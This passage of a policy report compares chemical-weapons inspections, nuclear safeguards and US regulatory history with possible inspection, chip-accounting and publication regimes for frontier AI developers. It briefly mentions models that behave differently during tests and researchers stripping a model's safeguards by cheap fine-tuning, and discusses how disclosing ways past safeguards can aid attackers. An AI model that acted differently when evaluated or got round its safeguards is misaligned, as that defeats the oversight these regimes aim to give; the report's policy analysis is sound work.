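An AI authority should therefore not rely on a power that someone has to invoke against a suspect. Regular inspections are easier for officials to order because they do not imply an accusation.

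### Managed access

A challenge inspection might take inspectors into a military base or a factory with valuable secrets. Managed access lets the inspected country protect anything unrelated to chemical weapons. The country can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit sample tests to checking for listed chemicals or their traces. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

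The treaty also limits how much confidential business information routine declarations reveal. For Schedule 3 chemicals, a plant reports its production in broad bands, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes.

National escorts help apply these rules. India's National Authority instructs its escort officers to protect a plant's confidential information and to clear up inspectors' doubts. These duties can conflict, for example when an escort objects to a useful question to spare a company trouble. The treaty deals with this by letting inspectors record any refusal in their report, which must also describe how well the country cooperated.

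Most of these methods could work at an AI developer, with some changes.

| Treaty method | Possible use at an AI developer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cover unrelated equipment | Hide unrelated source code and customer data | Inspectors have to confirm that it is unrelated |
| Log off computers | Little use | The computers hold the evidence |
| Test only for listed chemicals | Run a program that reports only whether a training run passed a compute threshold | The developer's logs may be incomplete |
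| Let inspectors pick some buildings at random | Let inspectors pick some training runs at random | One hidden run can easily escape |

If a developer has 200 training runs and inspectors pick 40, they have a 20 per cent chance of picking a single run that breaks the rules. If five runs break the rules, the chance of picking at least one is

1 − (160/200 × 159/199 × 158/198 × 157/197 × 156/196) ≈ 68 per cent.

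Random selection is therefore good at finding a widespread practice and poor at finding one secret project. It also works only if the list of 200 runs is complete.

### Exceptions in American law

The United States put the treaty into domestic law with a 1998 act. The State Department is the National Authority and works with a group of other agencies, according to OpenJurist's *22 USC 6711*. The Commerce Department handles most dealings with private companies, collecting their declarations and sending staff to accompany OPCW inspectors. Its original regulations, in the Federal Register (1999), required declarations from makers of ordinary organic chemicals because their plants might be able to produce warfare agents or precursors.

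If a company refuses a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant. A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal warrant, for which they must show probable cause. The treaty allows for such constitutional limits, as long as the government offers inspectors other evidence.

Congress also added two restrictions that are harder to reconcile with the treaty. The president can refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, and samples taken in the United States cannot go to a foreign laboratory.

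The treaty lets a government protect its security through managed access, but not refuse a challenge inspection altogether. US law nevertheless gives the president the power to refuse one. No president is known to have used that power, but the law still makes it harder for the United States to object if another country passes a similar one.

The American restriction on samples matters less for plants that make Schedule 3 or ordinary organic chemicals, because the treaty already requires the inspected country's consent before a sample leaves for an outside laboratory. For Schedule 2 plants and challenge inspections, the inspectors can decide to send a sample away, and at least two approved laboratories must then test it. In early 2026 the OPCW had 29 approved laboratories for environmental samples, in 24 countries. Under the American law, only laboratories in the United States could test a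 sample taken there, which makes a clean result less convincing to a suspicious foreign government.

If governments ever negotiate inspections of AI developers, the United States will probably want similar exceptions. A power to refuse inspections would be just as damaging, since most leading developers are American. A ban on taking model weights abroad would do much less harm, because foreign inspectors could test the model on the developer's premises.

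### Why biological weapons have no inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also bans a whole class of weapons and requires members to enforce the ban at home. It has no inspectorate and does not make members designate a national authority. Governments are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but many send nothing.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The draft would have required declarations from certain laboratories, including some biodefence laboratories, and would have allowed visits and investigations. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not reliably detect violations and would expose biodefence work and companies' commercial secrets. The negotiations collapsed, and members have not agreed on a replacement.

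The argument about cheating was stronger. A laboratory can use ordinary vaccine equipment to grow a dangerous organism from a tiny sample, then destroy the culture before inspectors arrive. Even if inspectors found the organism, that might not prove cheating, because researchers need it to develop a vaccine.

The argument about secrets was weaker, since chemical plants were already using managed access. But drug companies feared that inspectors could learn something valuable from a strain or a production process, and saw little to gain from the protocol. The American chemical industry had supported its own treaty partly for commercial reasons. The treaty required members to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with nonmembers three years after it took effect, so companies in a country that stayed out would have lost customers. AI developers could have a similar reason to support an agreement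 if its members sold advanced chips only to one another.

### What carries over to AI

The Convention's most useful idea for AI law is to set the threshold for declaration below the threshold for inspection. The UK Government (2025) tells companies that Schedule 2 declarations start at a tenth of the quantity that makes a plant liable to inspection. The national office therefore knows about a growing plant before inspectors need to visit it. An AI law could require declarations at 10^25 FLOP and inspections at 10^26, so that officials would know which developers were approaching the inspection threshold.

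The schedules also set lower thresholds for more dangerous chemicals. Most AI laws use one compute threshold for every kind of model, although the lapsed American reporting rule had a much lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Legislators could bring back that lower threshold. They should also copy the treaty's broad ban, which applies to dangerous conduct even when the lists are out of date, because a 27-month wait to update a list would be far too long for AI.

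Forecasts would be easy to adopt. A developer could declare a broad range for the compute it expects to use in its next large training run, to avoid revealing its exact plans, and update the forecast if it decided to train a larger model.

A single national office would let AI developers deal with one set of forms and deadlines instead of sending different reports about the same model to several authorities. Other agencies could still share the work, as they do in the American arrangement for chemicals. For example, the office could receive every declaration and pass classified testing to the NSA.

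AI inspectors would have a major advantage over the OPCW because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Inspectors could visit every developer several times a year instead of choosing which ones to inspect by lottery.

They would also have a much harder job once they arrived. Inspectors can weigh a tank of thiodiglycol and compare the result with the company's records. A test of a sample shows what the chemical is. A few answers from an AI model do not reveal everything it can do, and its weights do not show how many copies exist. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, copying the 800 gigabytes of the example model elsewhere would take

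(800 × 8) / 10 = 640 seconds, or about 11 minutes.

A government facing a challenge inspection could have five days before inspectors enter the site. The treaty's exit checks concentrate on vehicles and do not allow searches of people leaving, so an employee could walk out with an AI model on a portable drive. Chemical work often leaves traces in pipes and soil, whereas a developer that deletes a model may leave only logs, which it could alter.

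Inspectors could instead track the chips, which are much harder to copy or hide. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) name the Chemical Weapons Convention as one of their models. They propose a global registry of chips, controls on sales, and hardware limits that would stop a training run above a set amount of compute. They acknowledge that some of these methods are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes.

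A chip registry is the most practical part of the plan. Sellers and buyers could both report each shipment, and an office could check whether their reports match, as the OPCW does with chemicals. But a cluster of chips is like a multipurpose chemical plant. Inspectors can see how big it is without knowing what its owner uses it for, so they would still need the training records. The registry would also do little about a finished model that someone had already copied, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

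## National accounting under nuclear safeguards

A chip registry would keep accounts of chips, as governments already do for uranium and plutonium. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks on their nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out these checks, known as safeguards, but each country has to count its own material first.

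### Why each country keeps its own accounts

The duty to keep a national account of nuclear material comes from INFCIRC/153, the 1972 model for "comprehensive" safeguards agreements, which cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear material. Under paragraph 7, the government maintains the accounting system and the IAEA verifies its findings, partly through independent measurements, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Iran accepted the same duty in Article 7 of its agreement, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/214*.

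Inspectors could not do this work alone, because only a government can order a company to weigh its material, keep records and report losses. Without a declared figure, inspectors have nothing to compare their measurements with. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) traces the method to a plant at West Valley, New York, that extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plant already kept detailed accounts when IAEA inspectors first went there in 1969, because its customers were paying for the material it recovered. The customers usually sent their own agents to watch the measurements, and the IAEA later adopted many of the agents' methods.

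A country divides its plants into accounting areas where staff can measure all nuclear material that enters and leaves. Operators record each batch and keep the records for at least five years. The government reports each month's inventory changes to the IAEA within 30 days after the month ends, and sends a full balance within 30 days of each stocktake. If it suspects an unusually large loss, it must report without delay.

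IAEA inspectors compare these reports with the plant's records, measure nuclear material, take duplicate samples, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium and a week's notice at most others, but can make some visits unannounced. On a routine visit, they can enter only agreed "strategic points".

Reliable national accounts can reduce the number of inspections. The model agreement requires the IAEA to consider how promptly a country reports and the extent to which plant operators are independent of the national accounting system. But the IAEA cannot rely on the accounts alone, because the government may be diverting material. A national AI authority mainly has to check whether a developer is hiding something, but an international agency would also have to check whether the national authority is.

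### Looking for eight kilograms

For each area and period, the accounts produce one figure:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 6,600 kg in used fuel, ships 6,500 kg and has 390 kg left. The unaccounted-for amount is

300 + 6,600 − 6,500 − 390 = 10 kg.

Someone may have stolen the missing 10 kg of plutonium, or it may be stuck in the pipes. It may also never have existed, if someone overestimated the amount in a delivery.

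The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. The table combines the quantities and conversion times in the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary with the detection goals in the 2001 edition. Those goals applied to countries where the agency had not ruled out hidden nuclear activities.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts from it | Goal for detecting a diversion |
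|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, objected that a country can make bomb parts from separated plutonium in less than a month, and that a month is too short for diplomacy to stop it. Cochran also thought the 8 kg figure was about eight times too high.

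Even 8 kg is hard to find at a large plant. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, which would yield 6.6 tonnes of plutonium, according to industry figures reported by SRS Watch (2023). The IAEA expects the balance at such a plant to have a standard error of about 1 per cent:

0.01 × 6,600 kg = 66 kg, or about eight significant quantities.

The missing 10 kg in the example therefore does not prove that any material was diverted. If inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they can raise the alarm only when more than about 109 kg (1.645 × 66) is missing. The IAEA counts a 90 per cent chance of detection as high, and inspectors would have that chance only if the country diverted about 193 kg, or 24 significant quantities.

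Accounting for the plutonium every month makes a diversion easier to detect. The plant handles 550 kg a month, so a 1 per cent error is 5.5 kg, and a diversion of 8 kg would raise the alarm about 42 per cent of the time. Cochran estimated that a country with a large plant could take 8 kg in about a month without detection. On these figures the country would run a considerable risk, though the inspectors would still miss the diversion more often than not. Monthly figures are less reliable than this calculation assumes, because the plant keeps running during the count and nobody can directly measure the plutonium in its pipes and pumps.

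Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its own goals at large plutonium plants, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. The Japanese government points out that inspectors also have seals and surveillance, as the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *Data* page on Japan's plutonium acknowledges. This is a good reply, since stolen plutonium has to leave the building and cameras can monitor the exits without measuring anything, but it holds only if the inspectors know about every exit.

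### Iraq's undeclared sites

Even perfect accounts cover only declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, although it had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, the research centre where the IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared fuel. Inspectors had found that fuel in its recorded location, but their routine visits did not include the neighbouring buildings.

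The IAEA later acknowledged that its system had focused mainly on what countries declared and that it also had to look for what they left out. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which a country can add to its existing agreement. The protocol extends the declarations well beyond nuclear material. A country must describe every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its factories for certain nuclear equipment, its nuclear fuel research and its plans for the next ten years. It must also report exports of listed equipment every quarter, and the IAEA can ask the importing country to confirm them.

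Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples at any other location of their choosing, because dust from a wall can contain particles that reveal enrichment. A country that cannot provide access must try to satisfy the IAEA another way, such as at a neighbouring location. A country can also request managed access to protect secrets, as under the chemical treaty.

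With these rights, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the other buildings. They would still have needed a clue to find a secret site elsewhere. The protocol is also voluntary. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA concluded in the early 2020s that all nuclear material in 72 countries was in peaceful use. For 45 countries with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, it could conclude this only about declared material.

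### North Korea's refusal

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country declared a single campaign to separate plutonium from used fuel, but inspectors' samples indicated three, according to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019). One isotope of plutonium decays into americium, so the ratio of the two can show when the plutonium was separated. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) puts the most that North Korea could have extracted from its reactor's fuel by then at 8.8 kg, just over a significant quantity.

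In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two sites it suspected of holding waste from the undeclared campaigns. INFCIRC/153 allows special inspections when a country's information is inadequate, but the inspectors need the country's agreement to enter additional places. North Korea called the sites military and refused. In March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

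The IAEA's board can call on a country to act urgently, and can report it to the United Nations Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. According to the IAEA, its member states and the international community then decide how to respond. The board reported North Korea in April. In May the Security Council called on the country to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme, but the inspectors did not get into the two sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

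The accounting system worked in this case. Within a year of the first declaration, and more than a decade before the test, inspectors had evidence that the declaration was wrong. But they had no power to open the sites, and the governments that could have applied pressure disagreed about how much to use.

### Counting chips

AI chips are easier to account for than plutonium because each chip is a separate object that can have its own serial number. When an accounting area contains only countable items, the IAEA expects nothing to be unaccounted for and investigates any discrepancy.

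Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 90 days they perform

100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations,

or three times the threshold in California and New York.

If 1 per cent of the chips are missing from the records, someone could have 1,000 of them in a hidden building. Those chips would perform 3.1 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and would need about 290 days to reach the European threshold of 10^25. In a country with five million such chips, a 1 per cent gap is 50,000 chips, which could perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

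An authority should therefore set its tolerance as a number of chips instead of a percentage, as the IAEA does with kilograms. The number that can reach the European threshold in 90 days is

10^25 / (4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 3,200 chips,

and ten times as many would reach the American one. The 8 kg figure for plutonium has not changed in decades, but this one would have to fall as chips and training methods improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting compute thresholds whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed.

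Checking the count would take little work. If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, checking 230 serial numbers chosen at random gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99^230). An operator could try to hide the shortage by borrowing chips from another site until the inspectors leave, a trick the IAEA already plans for with nuclear material. Inspecting both sites on the same day would expose this.

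Officials cannot find unrecorded chips by counting the recorded ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, well above the 3,200 in the calculation. A registry that matched sales reports would help catch such a network, especially if officials also inspected some of the chips in person. But if each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a hidden site with 3,200 chips would draw only 4.5 megawatts, compared with 140 megawatts for the data centre with 100,000 chips. Officials who look only for huge data centres could miss the smaller site, just as the IAEA missed Iraq's programme.

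### Accounting for what the chips do

Officials who have accounted for every chip still do not know what the chips have been computing. They would need a second account, of operations, which has the same measurement problem as plutonium in pipes. The figure of 4 × 10^14 operations a second assumes that the chips achieve 40 per cent of a theoretical maximum of 10^15. If the true rate could be anywhere from 35 to 45 per cent, the 90-day total is between 2.7 and 3.5 × 10^26 operations. The difference between those two totals is almost eight times the European threshold.

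Exact measurements would not fully solve this. The data centre performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, and 1 per cent of that is 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. An operator could therefore train a model above the threshold during time it had logged as maintenance or customer queries, even if every chip were accounted for.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a possible check in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the developer's secrets. The method could reveal work on chips that the operator has reported as idle, but it would not by itself distinguish training from answering customers' queries.

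Authorities should have monitoring equipment installed before a data centre opens. Ehinger and Johnson report that installing data lines for inspectors in a finished reprocessing plant was almost impossible. At Rokkasho, engineers found during commissioning that the tank used for the first accurate measurement of dissolved fuel gave wrong pressure readings, and the operator had to cut away parts of the tank at great cost.

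Officials would learn from a complete account of operations how large a training run was, but not what the model can do, what data the developer used, whether the model behaves differently during tests or how many copies of its weights exist. Nuclear accounts are just as narrow, but 8 kg of plutonium is dangerous whoever has it, while the same 3,200 chips could train a weather model or a hacking agent.

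Some dangerous changes to a model also use far too little compute to show up in any compute account. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples for less than 20 cents. An authority with perfect chip records would still need to test models and inspect developers.

### An international agency that relies on national bodies

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would leave most of the work to national regulators. Each country would first require its developers to give notice of large training runs, protect their models, report on data centres and share test results. The agency would harmonise these national regimes and monitor whether they worked. It would begin with joint evaluations and the existing network of national institutes, and later try audits and inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would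 also promote research and help countries share the benefits.

Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified national regime could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control. A few governments could therefore enforce the agreement. The import ban would give countries that need foreign chips a strong reason to keep good accounts, but it would put much less pressure on a country that makes its own.

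Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. Accounts in these two countries would cover most of the world's capacity, but they are also the countries an agency would find hardest to pressure. Under nuclear safeguards, the treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, accept safeguards only at selected facilities and can withdraw material from them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An AI agency that made the same exception for both countries would have little of the world's capacity left to inspect.

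Critics of the nuclear comparison object that uranium is a physical substance and software is not. Belfield replies that frontier training needs huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, which inspectors can find and measure. This answers the objection for training but not for copying finished models. Belfield also accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large clusters less important.

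Gomes would build more of the controls into the chips. Chips could confirm what kind of work they were doing and limit the computing power available to unapproved work, so the controls would cover running and modifying a model as well as training it. That would close part of the gap, but billions of existing devices lack such features, and many smaller models already run on ordinary computers. Chips that report on their users also raise civil liberties concerns, which Gomes acknowledges.

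A second objection is that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas everyone knew what a nuclear bomb could do when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was negotiated. Supporters can reply that governments need less agreement to count chips than to limit their use. A government that doubts the risk of catastrophe may still want to know how much computing power its rivals have, or to stop smugglers from evading its export controls.

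Governments could also join to gain access to AI, as many joined the nuclear treaty partly for help with peaceful technology. Gomes argues that most countries cannot train frontier models and depend on open-weight ones, so restrictions without an alternative would drive users to places that nobody monitors. An agency that offered these countries computing time would probably attract more members than one that only sent inspectors. Members that agreed to count chips would still need to agree on what to do about a false count, which is where the response to North Korea broke down.

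Safeguards can also take a long time to set up. The IAEA approved the Additional Protocol six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and Belfield thinks building the AI institutions may take years or decades. National authorities can start earlier with the parts that need no treaty. For example, if American, European and Japanese officials recorded chip sales in the same format, they could compare exports with imports as soon as they agreed to share the data.

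## Independence, staffing, confidentiality and publication

Before the IAEA relies on a country's accounts of its nuclear material, it considers how independent the accounting system is of the companies that run the plants. A national AI authority needs the same independence from developers, and may also need protection from ministers who want those developers to succeed. Neither kind of independence helps much if the authority can't hire people who understand the models.

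### The 1974 split in nuclear regulation

A 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible both for encouraging American companies to build nuclear power plants and for licensing the plants and keeping them safe. These jobs conflicted most openly over emergency cooling, which floods a reactor's core if a pipe breaks. At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its cooling standards. The division that controlled much of their research money was also developing new reactors, so engineers who found problems had to report them to people who needed favorable results.

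In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its research, promotion and nuclear weapons work went to a separate agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The president nominates the NRC's five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

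The split meant that nobody at the NRC had the job of getting more reactors built, but it did not guarantee good decisions. In 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant keep running, largely to save its owner money. The commissioners' protection against dismissal now looks weaker. In June 2025 President Trump removed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause, and that year the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of other protected agencies while their lawsuits continued.

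### AI bodies in ministries that promote AI

The EU's AI Office resembles the AEC most closely, because it promotes an industry and has real powers over it. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page says the Office supports the development and adoption of trustworthy AI "while protecting people against risks". Its conflict of interest is probably milder than the AEC's. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a fine will rarely hurt a company that European politicians hope will succeed. Acting against a European developer, such as France's Mistral, would be a better test of the Office's independence.

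CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth. It cannot approve or forbid anything, so any conflict of interest would show mainly in what it tests and publishes. NIST expects it to look for dangers in American models and also to help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. When the center was renamed in 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). A damaging report on an American model could hurt sales that the department wants to promote, while one on a Chinese model could help them. Britain's AISI and South Korea's AI regulator also sit in ministries that promote technology.

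Brookings argued that there is no real conflict, because customers avoid models they don't trust and honest testing therefore helps the industry. This argument is good for faults that customers notice, such as unreliable answers, but much weaker when the harm would fall on people who aren't customers. The AEC could have argued in the same way that a reactor accident would ruin the nuclear industry, and its engineers still had trouble getting others to listen to them.

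Some members of Congress have considered moving the center to the Department of Energy, the Defense Department or the State Department, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Energy Department has national security expertise and powerful computers. But it also inherited the AEC's promotional work and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so the move might only transfer the center from one promoter to another. A body with legal powers would be better as a separate agency, but one that only tests would probably gain more from a protected right to publish than from a move.

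### Appointment, dismissal and conflicts of interest

The American center lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns after four days, a decision Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The center still had no permanent director in November.

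A bill to put the center into law would not have protected either director. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), known as the AI Security and Innovation Act, would have the Commerce Secretary appoint the director through the department's under secretary for standards. The bill sets no fixed term, does not limit the grounds for dismissal and adds no conflict-of-interest rule. It would expire five years after becoming law. The Commerce Secretary would also choose the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act.

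The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and without bias, but it gives no protected term to the director of the AI Office, who is a Commission official.

A fixed five-year term, with removal only for stated reasons, would be a sensible rule for any of these offices. In the United States, a determined president might ignore it or a court might strike it down. A duty to send Congress the reasons 30 days before a dismissal is easier to defend in court, but in January 2025 Trump ignored a similar duty when he dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct in federal agencies. Such rules are more useful against ordinary pressure, such as from a minister who would like to suppress a report but doesn't want to explain why its author was dismissed.

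General ethics law fills some of the gap on conflicts of interest. A federal criminal statute bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances, so a researcher who joins from a developer has to sell any shares in it or stay out of its cases. Federal rules also normally keep new officials away from cases involving their former employer for a year, unless an ethics official allows an exception. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a director who followed that rule strictly could miss a large part of the center's work. Treating a past job as a disqualification, as the White House seems to have done with Burns, does even more harm, because few people outside the developers know how to test these models.

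An independent director's findings can also be ignored. Transformer reports that the center tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls took the model offline, but that the center's findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. Reuters reports that a White House official has since cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as a reason to move the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. Supporters quoted by ABC News think the change could bring the center more prominence and money.

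H.R. 9363 offers a way to get that benefit without giving the White House control of the staff. The director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

### Budgets and staff

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | US CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | €46.5 million in a 2025 comparison | £66 million a year | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 |
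| Staff | More than 140 in all, with over 40 in the AI safety unit | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's staff |

Even with the loan, the American center has only about a sixth of AISI's funding, according to Transformer.

The European figures are the most worrying because the Office has the most to do. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that most people in the Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds. But AISI, which cannot issue binding orders, has a technical staff more than twice the size of that entire unit. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that the Office's scientific panel has 60 members, but they don't replace full-time investigators.

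Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office's two enforcement units had 71 people when the new powers began, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have

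71 + 40 = 111 people,

and will need another 49 over the following three years. The real gap is larger, because one of the units deals with AI regulation and compliance generally. The 2026 amendments also gave the Office sole charge of many systems that companies build on their own models. Pour Demain's figure is an estimate made before the Office had used its powers, so it could easily be wrong, but the Office is well short of it on any count.

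The FRONTIER Act would leave its own office worse off. The July text creates the post of Under Secretary in a single line among the definitions. Critics object that it authorises no budget, gives no special hiring powers and allows only narrow fees. Yet the office would have to write its main regulations within 180 days, then license auditors and read reports from every large developer. An earlier draft from the same two sponsors would have authorised $100 million for the existing center. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year, the most that House budget rules allowed.

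Fees could pay for some of this. The EU already charges very large online platforms for their supervision, up to 0.05 per cent of worldwide net income. Profit would be a poor basis for charging AI developers, because a company can lose money for years while it trains frontier models. The same percentage of turnover would raise

0.0005 × €30 billion = €15 million

from a developer with €30 billion in turnover, or about a third of the Office's funding in the table. The legislature should set the fee and collect it whatever the authority finds, so that a developer can't use it as leverage.

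### Pay and movement between government and developers

Even a well-funded body can struggle to fill posts, because developers often offer experienced researchers several times a government salary. AISI paid technical staff well above normal civil service rates, advertising salaries of up to about £145,000 in 2025, and hired with less bureaucracy. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, compared this approach to "great startups within government" in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to AISI that year, so European regulators are losing people to another government as well as to industry.

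H.R. 9363 would let the American center hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay scales, with basic pay up to the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000. If all 15 received the maximum, they would cost

15 × $290,000 = $4.35 million a year,

or about a fifth of the authorised budget. Some researchers would accept that for a few years out of public spirit. It probably won't keep many of them for a decade.

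The authority should plan for staff turnover. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, ran the American center's AI safety work before leaving in 2026. Outside experts like him have knowledge that career officials lack, but when they leave, they take knowledge of the government's tests with them. An authority can change its test questions after a senior tester leaves, and bar departing staff from representing a developer in cases they worked on. Short postings from universities and national laboratories are safer than staff loaned by developers, who would expect to return to the company they had been testing.

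### What to keep secret and whom to warn

An authority that tests models collects trade secrets, details of unreleased products and sometimes workable methods of committing serious crimes. It will lose developers' cooperation if these leak. But if it keeps everything secret, hospitals and banks can't protect themselves and the public can't tell whether it does its job.

Software security researchers have a useful practice for this. They tell the maker about a flaw privately, give it a fixed time to fix the flaw, often 90 days, and then publish. An AI authority could adapt this rule to different findings:

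| Finding | Whom to warn at once | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| A way past a model's safeguards | The developer, and others whose models may have the same weakness | A description after the fix or after 90 days, without the exact prompts |
| A flaw that a model found in other software | The maker of that software | The flaw, once users have had time to install a fix |
| A dangerous ability that nobody can remove | The developer, ministers and likely targets | That the ability exists, but not how to use it |
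| Signs of an imminent attack | The police and the intended victim | An account after the danger has passed |
| A developer's refusal or delay | Ministers and the legislature | The fact, in the next regular report |

Current laws cover little of this. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code but still lets them issue warnings. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it has no general duty to publish what it finds when it evaluates one. No statute requires AISI to publish anything, and the public often learns of its findings from developers' own reports on their models.

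H.R. 9363 lets the American director publish evaluations but doesn't require it. The bill also forbids the center from publishing information that a developer provides, unless the developer agrees. Suppose a company lends the center a model, and testers find that the model can break into a hospital's network. The company could argue that the finding came from information it provided. The separate power to publish evaluations supports the opposite reading, and Congress should resolve this by limiting developers' veto to their own records.

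### The June 2026 limits on the American center's reports

In June 2026 administration officials told the center, then still called CAISI, to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the president's new order on AI security. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 9 June from unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the center. Testing inside government was to continue.

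The pause was narrower than some later accounts suggest. ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, but NIST's list of the center's publications includes assessments of three Chinese models since June, guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. The list includes no new evaluation of a named American model in that period. In late 2024 the center had published evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

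Security is a serious argument for the limits. Criminals can learn which model to jailbreak from a report that it is unusually good at attacking power grids, and foreign spies can learn which weights to steal. Attackers can use details of how testers got past the safeguards as instructions. Hostile governments can also learn from published results what American testers can detect. The officials acted amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and Mythos's capabilities made that concern reasonable.

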